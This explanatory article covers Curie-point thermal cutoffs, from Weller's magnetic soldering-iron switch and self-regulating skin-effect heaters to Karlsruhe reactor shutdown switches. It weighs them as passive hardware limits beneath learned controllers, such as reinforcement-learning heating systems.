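# Curie-point thermal cutoffs as a model for hardware limits beneath learned AI controllers

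## What does it mean to put a thermal cutoff beneath a learned controller?

A thermal cutoff cuts power to a piece of equipment when some part of it gets too hot. Room heaters, hot plates and water heaters commonly contain one. A Curie-point cutoff uses a magnetic alloy. Ferromagnetic materials such as iron and nickel lose their strong magnetism above a certain temperature, called the Curie point, which differs for each material. If a switch is held closed by the attraction between a magnet and a piece of such an alloy, it will open when the alloy gets that hot, without any electronics or software. Some soldering irons have long used the effect to hold their temperature, and reactor engineers have tested it as a way of dropping control rods.

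Suppose a computer program sets the power of an electric heater, and that it learned its behaviour through training rather than following rules an engineer wrote. The program can command any power from zero to full, but all the heater's current must pass through a magnetic switch whose alloy rests against the hot part. What stays true of the heater whatever the program commands?

A little notation makes the answer short. Let *u* be the fraction of full power that the program commands, between 0 and 1. Let *s* be 1 while the switch is closed and 0 while it is open. The heater then receives

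*P* = *u* × *s* × *P*max

The program supplies *u*. The value of *s* depends on the temperature of the alloy and, close to the switching point, on whether the switch was open or closed a moment before. Once the alloy is hot enough to open the switch, *P* is zero for every possible *u*, whether the command is sensible, mistaken or sent by an intruder. We can make this claim without understanding the program, but it concerns only the temperature at one spot and holds only if the switch works. The cutoff also can't keep a house from freezing if *u* stays at zero.

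### The control loop, and what training changes

A control loop has a sensor, a rule that turns the measurement into a command, and an actuator (a valve, relay or motor) that carries out the command. The action changes what the sensor measures, so the next command depends on the effect of the last one. This is called feedback. The rule in an ordinary room thermostat can be as simple as turning the heat on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C.

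A learned controller still measures and acts in a loop, but its rule for choosing actions comes from training instead of being written by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for an occupied house. Every 30 minutes the controller receives measurements that include the temperature and humidity of each zone, the weather outside, the hour and the month. A neural network, called the policy, uses them to set the valve position for each heating circuit and the temperature of the water that the heat pump supplies. The team wrote a reward, a score for each step that favours comfort and low energy use, and a training algorithm adjusted the network inside a simulated copy of the house. Such training adjusts the policy to increase the sum *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, where each *r* is a later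 reward and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the distant future counts.

The learned controller kept the rooms within their comfort limits and the supply water around 34 °C, so these results don't suggest that learned controllers tend to overheat houses. But it is hard to know beforehand what the network will output when the measurements look unlike those in its training, whereas anyone can look up how the thermostat will respond to any temperature. Manjavacas and colleagues call their policy a black box, and they examined it with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to an output. Indoor temperature, humidity and the time of day and year mattered most, and wind hardly at all. That ranking is informative, but it doesn't limit what the network might command in unfamiliar conditions.

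The real house's sensors did not provide two of the measurements available in the simulation, so the team had to retrain the controller without them. Outdoor humidity and sunlight also differed from the weather file. The controller still behaved coherently, though it did better after the team adjusted the simulation. Indoor humidity jumped in ways the simulation had never produced, because people took showers and left the bathroom door open. The trial ran from late winter into a mild early spring, so the controller has not been tested in the coldest months.

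*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts such mismatches by where they enter: the starting state, the way the world responds to actions, the reward, the observations, or the way the hardware runs the policy (rounding its numbers, for instance). For a heater that has finished training, the house may start colder than any simulated house, someone may leave a window open, a sensor may drift, or an engineer may move the network to a cheaper chip. A change in the reward matters only if the controller is still learning, as some are. *From Data to Valves*, a 2026 paper on a valve controller in a working building, describes a learning run every night, so tests of last month's policy are weaker evidence of how tonight's will behave.

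Learned HVAC controllers have had little field testing. In a review cited by *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), Wang and Hong found that only 11% of the studies they examined had tested a controller in a real building. For homes, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) could find only 43 days of earlier peer-reviewed field tests in total, and added a month of their own in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*.

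A controller that is hard to predict can still be bounded, however. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026) certifies a heating policy after training. It uses a bound on how sharply the network's output can change as its input changes (a Lipschitz constant) to show that temperatures starting inside the permitted range would stay there, with a margin of about 2 °C. This is a real guarantee about a learned controller, but the work took place in simulation. Such a proof applies to a house only as far as the model matches the house, and models leave out things like the showers.

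Engineers can also put a programmed limit beneath a learned controller. Mulayim and colleagues added a fixed layer of code that refused any thermostat setting below 17 °C, whatever the policy's output, and the thermostat's own firmware also limited the settings. They note that a future controller that commands the equipment directly could cause physical damage if its outputs had no bounds. Such a layer is far easier to check than a neural network and may be enough for many purposes, but unlike a magnetic switch, it depends on a processor running the right code.

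### A regulator and a cutoff do different jobs

The soldering iron is an awkward model here because its magnetic switch is a regulator, which opens and closes repeatedly in normal use to hold the tip near a chosen temperature. The heater needs a cutoff, which should act only when normal control has failed. Engineers call the moment the cutoff acts the "trip".

CENELEC's *Automatic electrical controls* (2019), a European standard for temperature controls in household equipment, distinguishes thermostats from thermal cutoffs (spelled "cut-outs" in the standard). A thermostat cycles to keep a temperature between two values in normal operation, and the user may be able to set it. A thermal cutoff acts in abnormal operation and has no user setting. The switch that turns off a kettle when the water boils is in a separate category, the temperature limiter, because it acts in normal use but does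 not cycle.

Weller makes the best-known magnetic soldering irons, and by these definitions the switch in them is a thermostat. The datasheet *Magnastat Soldering iron 50 W* lists tips for five temperatures from 260 to 480 °C and describes the switching as a way to give extra power during soldering and less when the iron idles. *WTCP 51 Manuel D'utilisation*, the manual for a related Weller station, calls the process "temperature regulation" and describes the current returning by itself as the tip cools.

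The same alloy could serve as a regulator or a cutoff, though a cutoff's trip temperature would be well above the normal working range. The two uses call for different evidence. A fault in a regulator shows up quickly, as a soldering tip that stays cold or scorches the work, but a cutoff may sit closed for years, and a fault in it can stay hidden until the heater overheats. CENELEC therefore requires more of an electromechanical cut-out than of a thermostat. Tests must show that the cut-out's operating temperature falls within the maker's declared spread when new, and that it has not drifted too far after ageing or repeated use. A record of good service in soldering irons would not provide that evidence for a cutoff in a heater.

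How a cutoff resets also matters. Some cutoffs restore the current after cooling, while others stay open until someone resets them by hand or replaces a part. If the controller were stuck at full power, a self-resetting cutoff would keep opening and closing for as long as the fault lasted, regulating the heater near the trip temperature in place of the controller.

### Passive, inherent and fail-safe

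People often use "passive", "inherently safe" and "fail-safe" interchangeably to describe devices like the magnetic switch. The nuclear industry did the same, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tried to end the habit with its report *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (TECDOC-626, 1991).

The IAEA defines a passive component as one "which does not need any external input to operate". According to the agency, a device needs three things to move from its normal state to its safe state: a signal to start the action, a force to carry it out, and a means of continuing in the new state. It calls the signal "intelligence", which here can be as little as a change in pressure. A device is passive if it contains all three within itself and active if it depends on outside inputs.

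The alloy in a magnetic soldering iron is a temperature sensor, though people often say the iron works without one. Weller's manual calls it the "ferromagnetic temperature sensor", and IEEE Spectrum's *Want a Temperature-Controlled Cordless Soldering Iron?* says the system provides temperature feedback and control without electronics. The alloy's placement matters because it responds to its own temperature. If it is in poor contact with the hot part, the switch will open too late.

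Inherent safety is a much stronger property. The IAEA reserves the term for cases where the choice of materials or design has eliminated a hazard. A plant containing nothing combustible, for example, is inherently safe against fire. A heater would be inherently safe against overheating if its element could not reach a dangerous temperature even at full power under a blanket. A heater that relies on a magnetic switch is not inherently safe, because it can still overheat if the switch fails.

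In the IAEA's usage, a device is fail-safe with respect to a particular fault if that fault leads directly to a safe condition. It may not be fail-safe with respect to other faults. In Weller's arrangement, current flows only while the magnet holds on to the alloy, so a magnet that lost its strength would leave the heater off. The switch is fail-safe with respect to that fault, but not with respect to welded contacts, which would leave the heater dangerously on.

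Passivity also comes in grades. The IAEA describes four, and every grade rules out continuous outside power.

| Category | What it allows | Examples from the IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| A | No moving parts, no moving fluid, no outside signal | Fuel cladding, hardened buildings |
| B | Moving fluid | Cooling by natural circulation of air or water |
| C | Moving mechanical parts | Check valves, relief valves, some temperature trip mechanisms |
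| D | An outside signal to start an otherwise passive action | Gravity-driven control rods that fail-safe trip logic releases |

A switch with a moving magnet belongs in Category C. The IAEA's 1991 report does not mention such a switch, but the classification is an easy inference because the device has a moving part, needs no external signal, and resembles the temperature trip mechanisms that the agency lists. For a cutoff beneath a learned controller, the distinction between Categories C and D matters most. A Category D device that would work perfectly once signaled does nothing if the signal never comes. If the signal has to come from the computer that runs the controller, the heater's safety depends on that computer again.

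*Passive Shutdown Systems for Fast Neutron Reactors* (IAEA, 2020) makes a similar distinction for reactors. It lists as a general requirement that a shutdown device work without any intelligent sensing instrument or control system. It classes simple thermostatic switches as "non-intelligent" because they act directly on the shutdown circuit, through a few simple components and in an obvious manner.

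The IAEA warns, however, that "passivity is not synonymous with reliability or availability", and still less with adequacy for the task. Passive devices avoid some failures, such as loss of power or an operator who does nothing, but they can still break, and people can still tamper with them. During the drafting of the 1991 report, experts argued over whether to call check valves passive, because some doubted that the valves were reliable enough. The report defines passivity by principle of operation and treats reliability as a separate matter, to be achieved through design, manufacture and maintenance. A magnetic switch can only turn the heater off, and the report acknowledges that active systems can control a process far more precisely.

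### Protecting the heater or limiting the computer

The switch described so far is in the heater's power line, where it protects equipment that an AI system controls. A switch could also go in the power line of the computer that runs the AI system. The hardware might look nearly the same, but its purpose would be very different.

In the heater, the switch trips at a temperature that is itself the harm it exists to prevent, or is very close to it, so no one has to work out why the controller asked for too much power. In the computer, heat is a by-product of calculation, and a processor can run hotter while forecasting the weather than while helping someone break into a bank. A thermal cutoff would usefully protect the chip from damage, but it would respond to harmful behaviour only if that behaviour made the chip too hot.

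The appliance standards and the IAEA's reports are about protecting equipment. Using their ideas to limit AI is an argument by analogy, and it requires a physical quantity that reliably rises with the harm, as temperature does in a heater.

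## How does a Curie-point soldering tip regulate its own temperature?

In a Weller soldering iron, the magnetic alloy is a small slug of nickel and iron at the back of the tip. As the slug nears its Curie temperature, its pull on the switch's magnet weakens. This weakening is basic physics, but the exact temperature at which the switch moves also depends on a spring, a piece of steel and a gap of less than half a millimetre.

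### Why heat destroys magnetism

Each atom of iron or nickel acts as a tiny magnet. In a ferromagnetic material, these magnets line up with their neighbours even without an outside magnet. Tsymbal explains in *Magnetic properties of materials* that the cause is mainly electrical. Quantum mechanics keeps electrons with parallel spins apart, but electrons with opposite spins can come close together, and their repulsion then raises the energy. In iron, cobalt and nickel, parallel spins have the lower energy. This effect, called the exchange interaction, acts only between the nearest atoms, but it is as strong as a magnetic field of about 1,000 tesla, hundreds of times the field in a hospital MRI scanner.

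Heat jostles the atomic magnets out of line. Each one that turns away also weakens the alignment of its neighbours, so the loss speeds up as the temperature rises. Mean-field theory, the simplest account of this, replaces an atom's individual neighbours with their average. Let *m* be the magnetisation as a fraction of its greatest possible value. For the simplest kind of atomic magnet, with no outside field,

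*m* = tanh(*m* × *T*c / *T*)

Here *T* is the temperature and *T*c the Curie temperature, both in kelvin. The function tanh(*x*) is close to *x* when *x* is small and levels off at 1 when *x* is large. The *m* on the right is the alignment of the neighbours, and the *m* on the left is the alignment they produce in the atom. Since every atom is also a neighbour, the two must be equal.

Zero always satisfies the equation, and above the Curie temperature it is the only solution. At twice the Curie temperature, for example, neighbours with a small alignment *m* produce an alignment of only about *m*/2, so any chance alignment dies away. Below the Curie temperature, a small alignment produces a larger one, and it keeps growing until tanh levels off. Solving the equation at several temperatures gives the figures below, with the last column calculated for an alloy with a Curie temperature of 400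 °C.

| *T* / *T*c | Magnetisation *m* | Temperature of the example alloy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.96 | 63 °C |
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 333 °C |
| 0.95 | 0.38 | 366 °C |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 393 °C |
| 1.00 | 0 | 400 °C |

The example alloy still has more than half its magnetisation at 333 °C and loses the rest over the next 67 degrees. Just below the Curie temperature, *m* is close to √(3(1 − *T*/*T*c)), and Wannier points out in *Statistical Physics* that this curve meets zero with infinite slope. That steepness makes the effect useful in a switch, because a small change in temperature produces a large change in pull.

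Wannier compares the theory with measurements on iron, nickel, cobalt and magnetite and finds close agreement. Tsymbal is more reserved, because the atomic magnets fluctuate strongly very near the Curie temperature and a theory built on averages can't describe these fluctuations. The error matters little to a maker of soldering irons, who can measure the temperature at which a finished switch opens.

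The slug contains many small regions, called domains. The atoms within each domain line up, but different domains point in different directions and largely cancel, so the slug is not itself a permanent magnet. A nearby magnet lines the domains up, and the slug then attracts the magnet. The magnet's field also adds a term inside the tanh in the equation, as the lecture notes *mean-field ferromagnetism* (2025) show, so a trace of magnetisation survives slightly above the Curie temperature. The pull on the magnet therefore fades quickly but smoothly, and the switch's abrupt movement must come from the mechanism.

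### Choosing the alloy

In mean-field theory, the Curie temperature is proportional to the strength of the exchange interaction multiplied by the number of neighbours each atom has. Changing an alloy's composition changes both. NETZSCH's *Curie Temperature*, a materials-testing company's glossary entry, gives 770 °C for iron and 354 °C for nickel. According to Total Materia, a materials database, an alloy of the two with 36% nickel has a Curie temperature of about 280 °C, lower than either pure metal, and one with 50% nickel exceeds 565 °C. These approximate values imply that each extra percentage point of nickel in this range adds something like 20 °C, so a manufacturer has to control the composition closely. Adding copper can lower the Curie temperature below the freezing point of water, which is useful for protecting things that run cooler than a soldering iron.

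In *Soldering Iron Having Temperature Control Means*, Weller (1965) suggests making the switch from an iron alloy with about 43% nickel, or from a commercial alloy with 48% nickel and 3% molybdenum. He warns that traces of carbon, sulphur and oxygen can alter the metal's magnetic properties. No dial or command can change the metal's Curie temperature after it is cast.

### Weller's switch

Carl Weller applied for his first patent on the idea in 1958 and received it in 1960, according to Steve's Antique Technology, a collector's website. That patent already included the temperature-sensitive slug, the movable magnet and the switch. The 1965 patent improves the mechanism and makes it a single unit that a factory can assemble and adjust before putting it into the handle.

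Most irons of the time had no temperature control. They got hotter until they lost heat to the air as fast as the element supplied it. Weller explains that a 55-watt iron without control needed a bulky shell and tip to settle at about 650 °F (343 °C), and wasted much of its power heating the room. A slimmer iron wasted less but idled at about 1,000 °F (538 °C), which quickly ruined the tips. Manufacturers had tried bimetal strips, thermocouples and other thermostats, but Weller lists their problems as instability, short life, cost and poor control of the tip during soldering.

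His mechanism has these parts, from the tip back towards the handle:

- The alloy slug, which fits tightly into the rear of the copper tip.
- A stainless-steel tube with a thin non-magnetic cap that presses against the slug.
- A cylindrical permanent magnet inside the tube, free to slide 0.015 inch (0.38 mm).
- A fixed steel bushing, a ring that attracts the magnet from behind. A non-magnetic spacer 0.032 inch thick keeps the two from touching.
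- A push rod that runs from the magnet through the bushing into the handle.
- Two electrical contacts, one on a pivoting arm and the other on a flexible strip.
- A coil spring behind the pivoting arm, which pushes the contacts together.

Both the slug and the bushing attract the magnet. The bushing is ordinary steel and the magnet is Alnico, an alloy with a Curie temperature of 850 °C according to NETZSCH, so the magnetism of these two parts doesn't change much at soldering temperatures. The slug's pull, however, weakens greatly as it heats. When the slug is cold, it pulls the magnet harder than the bushing does, so the magnet sits forward and the spring closes the contacts. When the slug is hot, the bushing draws the magnet back, and the push rod forces the contacts apart.

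The whole unit floats on a bowed spring that keeps its front end against the slug. Replacement tips vary slightly in length, and users tighten them with different force. If the tube were rigid, some tips would leave a gap between the cap and the slug, and the magnet would start farther away than the designer intended.

### The force balance

Weller gives the forces for one practical example, in grams, meaning the weight of that many grams.

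| | Switch open | Switch closed |
|---|---|---|
| Bushing pulls the magnet back | 39 | 26 |
| Spring pushes the magnet forward | 18 | 0 |
| Pull the slug needs | More than 21, to close the switch | At least 26, to keep it closed |

With the switch open, the magnet is close to the bushing, which pulls it with a force of 39 grams. The spring offsets 18 of those, so the slug must supply more than 21 to bring the magnet forward. With the switch closed, the magnet is farther from the bushing, and the bushing's pull drops to 26 grams. The flexible contact strip has bent and now cancels the spring's force, so the slug alone must hold the magnet against the full 26 grams. The switch opens when the slug's pull falls below that.

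The switch can settle because a gap forms when it opens. The slug releases the magnet when its pull drops to 25 grams, which is more than the 21 grams needed to bring the magnet back. But the magnet then moves 0.015 inch away from the slug, and at that distance the slug pulls less strongly at the same temperature. If the pull drops below 21 grams, the magnet stays back.

Suppose that moving the magnet away multiplies the slug's pull by a factor *r*. The switch opens when the pull at close range falls to 26 grams and closes when the pull at long range reaches 21 grams, which corresponds to 21/*r* grams at close range. That is more than 26 grams as long as *r* is less than 21/26, or about 0.81. The patent doesn't give *r* for the slug, but the bushing's pull falls by a third over the same distance. If the slug's pull did the same, the switch would not close again until the slug had cooled enough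 to pull with 31.5 grams at close range, about a fifth more than when it opened. The difference between the opening and closing temperatures is the switch's hysteresis.

The same geometry makes the movement abrupt. As soon as the magnet begins to slide back, the slug's pull weakens and the bushing's pull strengthens, so the magnet keeps moving until it reaches the spacer. Contacts that stayed half open would arc and wear much faster.

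The switch opens slightly below the Curie temperature because the magnet releases as soon as the pull drops below 26 grams, when the slug is still somewhat magnetic. At the Curie temperature, the slug would have almost no pull left. The difference is small because magnetisation falls steeply as the slug nears that temperature. Weller's *WTCP-S* (2002), the manual for a later soldering station, likewise describes the magnet as releasing while the sensor "approaches" the Curie point. The Curie temperature is thus roughly the highest temperature at which a healthy switch can open, and the forces on the magnet determine how far below it the switch opens.

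At idle, the heater in Weller's 1965 iron runs 30 to 40% of the time. For a 55-watt element, that is an average of 17 to 22 watts. When the tip loses heat to cold metal, the switch stays closed longer, and the spare power brings the tip back up to temperature. Weller's *WTCPT Soldering Station*, a later data sheet, gives a recovery time of 11 seconds after a drop of 100 °F.

The user changes the working temperature by changing the tip. The patent describes tips with slugs for 600, 700 and 800 °F (316, 371 and 427 °C), and Weller recommends choosing alloys that open the switch near the top of each tip's intended range.

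The iron regulates its temperature the same way whatever the source of electricity. The soldering iron in the 2002 station runs on 24 volts, alternating or direct current. An IEEE Spectrum editor bought the switch, heater, barrel and tip as spare parts and mounted them in a flashlight with six lithium-ion cells, and the iron worked as it had on a transformer.

### A heater without a switch

*Alternating current electrically resistive heating element having intrinsic temperature control* (Carter and Krumme, 1981) describes a copper heater with a thin ferromagnetic coating. As the coating nears its Curie temperature, the current moves from the coating into the copper, where it produces much less heat. This limits the heater's temperature without moving parts or interrupting the current.

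The design relies on the skin effect. A rapidly alternating current crowds towards the surface of a conductor, and its density falls off exponentially with depth. The depth at which it has fallen to about 37% of its surface value is called the skin depth:

δ = √(2 / (μσω))

Here σ is the electrical conductivity of the material and ω is 2π times the frequency of the current. The permeability μ measures how strongly the material magnetises in response to a field. In a ferromagnetic alloy, μ is typically hundreds of times its value in empty space, but it falls almost to that value at the Curie temperature.

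When the heater is cold, μ is large and the skin depth is small. The current stays in the coating, which conducts poorly and gets hot. As the coating approaches its Curie temperature, μ drops sharply, the skin depth grows, and the current spreads into the copper. *High Efficiency Autoregulating Heater*, a later patent on the same kind of device, gives an example in which the permeability drops by a factor of 200, so the skin depth grows by a factor of √200, or about 14. One iron in that patent runs at 13.5 MHz. At that frequency, the formula gives a skin depth of about 8 micrometres when cold and 115 when hot for a nickel-iron alloy of typical resistivity. The patent's preferred coating is also about 8 micrometres thick, so it carries most of the current when cold and very little when hot.

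The heat produced is

*P* = *I*² × *R*

where *I* is the current and *R* the resistance of the heater. If the supply holds *I* constant, the power falls in step with the resistance. Carter and Krumme estimate that the resistance of a solid ferromagnetic conductor drops by a factor of 10 to 25 at the Curie temperature, and that a copper core makes the drop far larger. The heater settles at the temperature where the power going in equals the heat going out. Because the power falls so steeply near the Curie temperature, a tip that is losing a lot of heat and one that is losing little settle at nearly the same temperature.

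Each point along the heater also regulates its temperature separately. In a cone-shaped soldering tip, the current is most concentrated at the narrow end, which would normally overheat. In Carter and Krumme's tip, that end reaches its Curie temperature first and its resistance drops while the rest keeps heating. Weller's slug, by contrast, can respond only to the temperature at the back of the tip.

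The tip needs a nearly constant current to regulate itself. A wall socket or a battery supplies a roughly constant voltage *V*, so the power would be *V*²/*R*. When the resistance fell, the power would rise, and the heater would get hotter just when it should be cooling. The current can vary a little, though. *High Efficiency Autoregulating Heater* derives the condition that *I*²*R* must fall whenever *R* falls. For small changes, this means that if the resistance drops by 10%, the current may rise by no more than about 5%. A cheaper supply can meet that condition, but the tip then holds its temperature less tightly.

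Vinen (2014), in *Thermaltronics TMT-2000S-K Soldering Station*, reviewed a commercial iron of this general type. It heats the tip through a coil at 470 kHz, with up to 60 watts, and has no temperature knob. The maker specifies that the idle temperature stays within 1.1 °C in still air, and Vinen could solder large copper areas and then small components without adjusting anything.

### How each design can fail

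A well-known fault in switches is that the small arc formed as the contacts meet or part can weld them together. In Weller's switch, the moving contact travels about 0.010 inch before it meets the other one. The spring keeps pushing, so the flexible strip bends, and because the moving contact swings on a pivot, the two faces slide against each other. Weller intends this wiping to break any weld. Engineers already knew the problem from other thermostats. An earlier patent, *Circuit controller*, describes a switch whose contacts wipe strongly as they separate, to shear a weld that formed when they met.

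Weller also winds the heating wire in two layers that run in opposite directions, so that their magnetic fields cancel. Otherwise the heater's alternating field would pull on the magnet, and the contacts would tend to open at the peak of the current, always with the current flowing in the same direction. This would carry metal from one contact to the other.

These measures reduce the chance of a weld, but little force is available to break one. Once the slug has lost all its pull, only the bushing draws the magnet back, with 26 grams of force, and further heating can't increase that. If the contacts welded, the heater would run continuously at 2.5 to 3.3 times its average idle power. A switch used as a cutoff would have a further disadvantage, because its contacts might go years without moving and so get no wiping.

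A less obvious danger in the 1965 design is that a weakened magnet could leave the heater on. Normally, the heater is on only while the slug holds the magnet forward. But the spring pushes the contacts together, and only the bushing's pull on the magnet holds them apart. If that pull fell from 39 grams to below 18, the spring would close the switch however hot the slug became. The pull of a magnet on soft steel varies roughly with the square of the magnet's strength, so losing about a third of the strength would be enough. Alnico's high Curie temperature makes such a loss unlikely in normal soldering, but things other than heat can also weaken a magnet.

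Other faults are safer. If the spring broke, the slug would have to overcome the full 39 grams, and the heater would probably stay off. Taking the tip out also turns the iron off, because only the bushing then attracts the magnet, and the company presents this in its 2002 manual as protection for the heating element. But in *W60P(D)-W100P(D) Series*, a repair sheet for related irons, Weller warns that a tool whose tip has lost its sensor "will not heat or may overheat". In the 2002 manual, the company also tells users to keep the heater away from iron and alternating fields, which can disturb the regulation. A piece of iron beside the magnet would attract it at any soldering temperature.

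Anyone can also raise the limit by fitting a hotter tip. Replacing a 600 °F tip with an 800 °F one raises the switching temperature by 111 °C, and the iron still works as designed. The switchless iron that Vinen reviewed has three series of tips, ranging from 325 to 475 °C, and changing them takes less than 30 seconds. Easy replacement is convenient in a soldering iron but would be a serious weakness in a protective device, because a person with access to the hardware could swap the alloy, even though a program that controlled the heater's power couldn't. A cutoff would therefore need its slug permanently fixed to the part it protects.

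The switchless heater has no contacts to weld and no magnet or spring to wear out. If its magnetic coating cracked or peeled off, more of the current would flow in the copper and the heater would probably run cooler. Its weak point is the power supply, because a fault that let the current rise could overcome the regulation. If the resistance falls tenfold at the Curie temperature, a current 3.2 times as large restores the full heating power. *Ferromagnetic Element with Temperature Regulation* (Hall, 1989) describes elements that carry far more current than they need to pass their effective Curie temperature, so this is a practical possibility. The power also never falls to zero. A 60-watt heater with a tenfold drop in resistance would still draw 6 watts above its Curie temperature, and if thick insulation let only 5 watts escape, it would keep getting hotter.

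For faults in the heater alone, Carter and Krumme's design is closer to fail-safe than Weller's, because its likely failures reduce the heat, while a welded contact in Weller's leaves the heater fully on. But this advantage depends on the supply limiting the current. A learned controller that set the current directly could push the heater past its Curie temperature with a large enough command. Weller's switch, when it works, cuts the power to zero for every command and with any ordinary supply, so it is the better starting point for a cutoff. A designer could improve it by reversing the spring, so that it opened the contacts and only the slug's pull kept them closed. A weak magnet would then leave the heater off, and the spring would help the bushing break a weld.

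## Has a Curie-point device been used as a backup to an active control system?

Since the 1970s, engineers have worked on Curie-point devices as a backup way to shut down nuclear reactors. Teams in Germany and Japan have run such devices inside experimental reactors, but only as test equipment. The German tests showed that a magnetic switch could still trip within a few degrees of its intended temperature after long exposure to heat and radiation. In the published tests, no one let a reactor overheat to see whether the device would stop it.

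### Why reactors needed another way to shut down

The devices are for fast reactors, which sustain the chain reaction with high-energy neutrons and are usually cooled with liquid sodium. Rods of neutron-absorbing material hang above the core. When something goes wrong, an electronic protection system releases them, and they drop into the core and stop the reaction.

If the sodium pumps fail and the control rods stay up, the sodium slows down, gets hotter and may boil. In a large core, losing sodium from the middle speeds up the chain reaction, which produces more heat. The IAEA's 2020 report on passive shutdown warns that the core of one large Japanese design could break up within 10 to 20 seconds of such a failure. Operators can't be expected to diagnose the problem and act in that time.

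A 1970s review of commercial water-cooled reactors estimated that a typical protection system would fail about once in 100,000 demands (10⁻⁵). That implied about two accidents without a shutdown in every 10,000 reactor-years, a rate the IAEA describes as generally unacceptable. Designers of fast reactors responded with duplicate and dissimilar equipment, and by the 1990s they were calculating failure chances of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. The IAEA has doubts about these figures because there is little data on how often control rods fail to enter the core. It considers stuck rods a more important fault than failed electronics. Pressurised-water reactors can also inject boron, a neutron absorber, into their coolant, but existing fast reactors depend on the rods alone.

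Designers therefore wanted a further device that would work after the protection system had failed. The IAEA rules out intelligent sensors and any reliance on the control system. It also requires the device to be fail-safe, to share as few causes of failure as possible with the main protection, and to act quickly enough to prevent damage to the core. The ability to test and reset the device in place is desirable but not mandatory. The designers of Russia's BN-800 reactor also required the device to stay inactive in accidents that the main system is meant to handle. They preferred temperature as the trigger because the sodium gets hotter when there is too little flow or too much power.

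Argonne National Laboratory's *Development of Self-Actuated Shutdown Systems for LMFBR Plants*, which covers work from fiscal year 1975, describes an early design in which a permanent magnet holds an absorber above the reactor core. When the coolant heats part of the magnetic circuit past its Curie point, the magnet releases the absorber. The laboratory demonstrated the principle in air and in still sodium, but not in a reactor.

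### The Karlsruhe switch

The Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Center in Germany developed the idea further. *Inherently Effective Shutdown System with Curie Point Controlled Sensor/Switch Unit* (Bojarsky, Müller and Reiser, 1992) describes a switch 38 mm wide and 208 mm long that sits in the hot sodium just above a fuel element. The switch carries the current for an electromagnet elsewhere that holds the absorber rods.

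The switch works as follows:

1. In normal operation, permanent magnets hold up a small iron weight. The weight bridges two electrical contacts, so current flows to the electromagnet.
2. The magnetic flux on its way to the weight passes through part of the switch's outer wall, which is an alloy of 65% nickel and 35% iron. Fins on the wall help it take up heat from the sodium.
3. Near 600 °C, the alloy's Curie temperature, the wall stops carrying the flux. Most of the flux moves to a side path called a shunt, and the weight falls.
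4. The circuit opens, the electromagnet loses its grip, and the rods drop into the core.

A badly weakened magnet can leave Weller's soldering iron on, but in the Karlsruhe switch gravity pulls the contacts apart, so a weakened magnet shuts the reactor down. The switch also stays open after it cools, because the fallen weight is too far away for the magnets to lift.

At the normal operating temperature of 560 °C, the magnets pull on the weight with a force of 1.4 newtons (N). The weight pulls down with 0.7 N, so the magnets have twice the force they need to hold it.

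The alloy's loss of magnetisation agrees well with mean-field theory, given how simple the theory is. The operating temperature is 833 K (560 °C) and the Curie temperature is 873 K, a ratio of 0.954. At that ratio, the mean-field equation gives about 36% of full magnetisation. Bojarsky and colleagues show that the greatest flux density the alloy can carry falls from 1.45 tesla at absolute zero to 0.5 tesla at 560 °C, about 34% of its value at absolute zero.

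Small changes in temperature make little difference to the pull, even though the alloy has lost two-thirds of its magnetism, because the switch needs a flux density of only 0.13 tesla in the alloy, about a quarter of what the alloy can carry at 560 °C. By the mean-field equation, the alloy begins to restrict the flux only about 2 °C below its Curie temperature. Bojarsky and colleagues give a range of about 4 °C for the whole decline from full pull to release.

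The switch opens when the flux density has dropped to 0.09 tesla. Magnetic pull varies with the square of the flux density, so the pull falls to

1.4 N × (0.09 / 0.13)² ≈ 0.67 N

This is about half the original pull and just less than the weight. The Karlsruhe report also gives a force of 0.3 N at the moment of switching, which would correspond to about 0.06 tesla. The lower figure may describe the pull that remains once the alloy has lost nearly all its magnetism, but the weight falls in either case.

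The designers chose a 1.5 mm alloy wall as a compromise. A thicker wall spreads out the flux and makes the trip temperature more precise, but it also takes longer to heat.

### How fast it would act

To estimate the response time, Bojarsky and colleagues considered a pump failure that halves the sodium flow in 5.7 seconds. The sodium leaving the fuel reaches 600 °C after about 3.7 seconds, and the inner surface of the alloy reaches it 1.5 seconds later, at 5.2 seconds. The electromagnet lets go 0.45 seconds after that, just under 2 seconds after the sodium reaches 600 °C.

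The first delay comes from a computer model, for which the team had to estimate the alloy's thermal conductivity from that of a similar alloy. The second was measured on a mock-up of the electromagnet. After the circuit opened, the coil current took time to die away, and the holding force fell from about 2,000 N to 400 N, the weight of the rods. The total doesn't include the time the rods take to fall.

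Separating the switch from the electromagnet speeds up the response, because only a small piece of metal has to heat up and engineers can put it directly over the fuel they want to monitor. The electromagnet can then use iron with a much higher Curie temperature, so its holding force hardly changes as the sodium heats.

### What the tests covered

A prototype ran for 440 days in the laboratory at about 560 °C, under protective gas. The team heated it to its trip point at irregular intervals and found no measurable change in the magnetic forces. They then built eight more switches and put three in a sodium-filled capsule inside KNK II, an experimental fast reactor at Karlsruhe. Three others spent about a year in an identical capsule in the laboratory.

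| Switch | Length of test | Spread in trip temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory prototype | 440 days | About 1.5 °C |
| Three switches in the laboratory capsule | About 12 months | Less than 1.5 °C |
| Middle switch in the reactor | 120 full-power days | 2.5 °C |
| Upper switch in the reactor | 120 full-power days | 4 °C |
| Lowest switch in the reactor | 120 full-power days | None: heaters could not bring it to 600 °C |

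A full-power day is one day at full power or the equivalent at lower power. The team had planned 180 full-power days, but the reactor ran mostly at 60% power. At that level, radiation inside the capsule supplied less heat than expected, and the electric heater on the lowest switch couldn't make up the difference.

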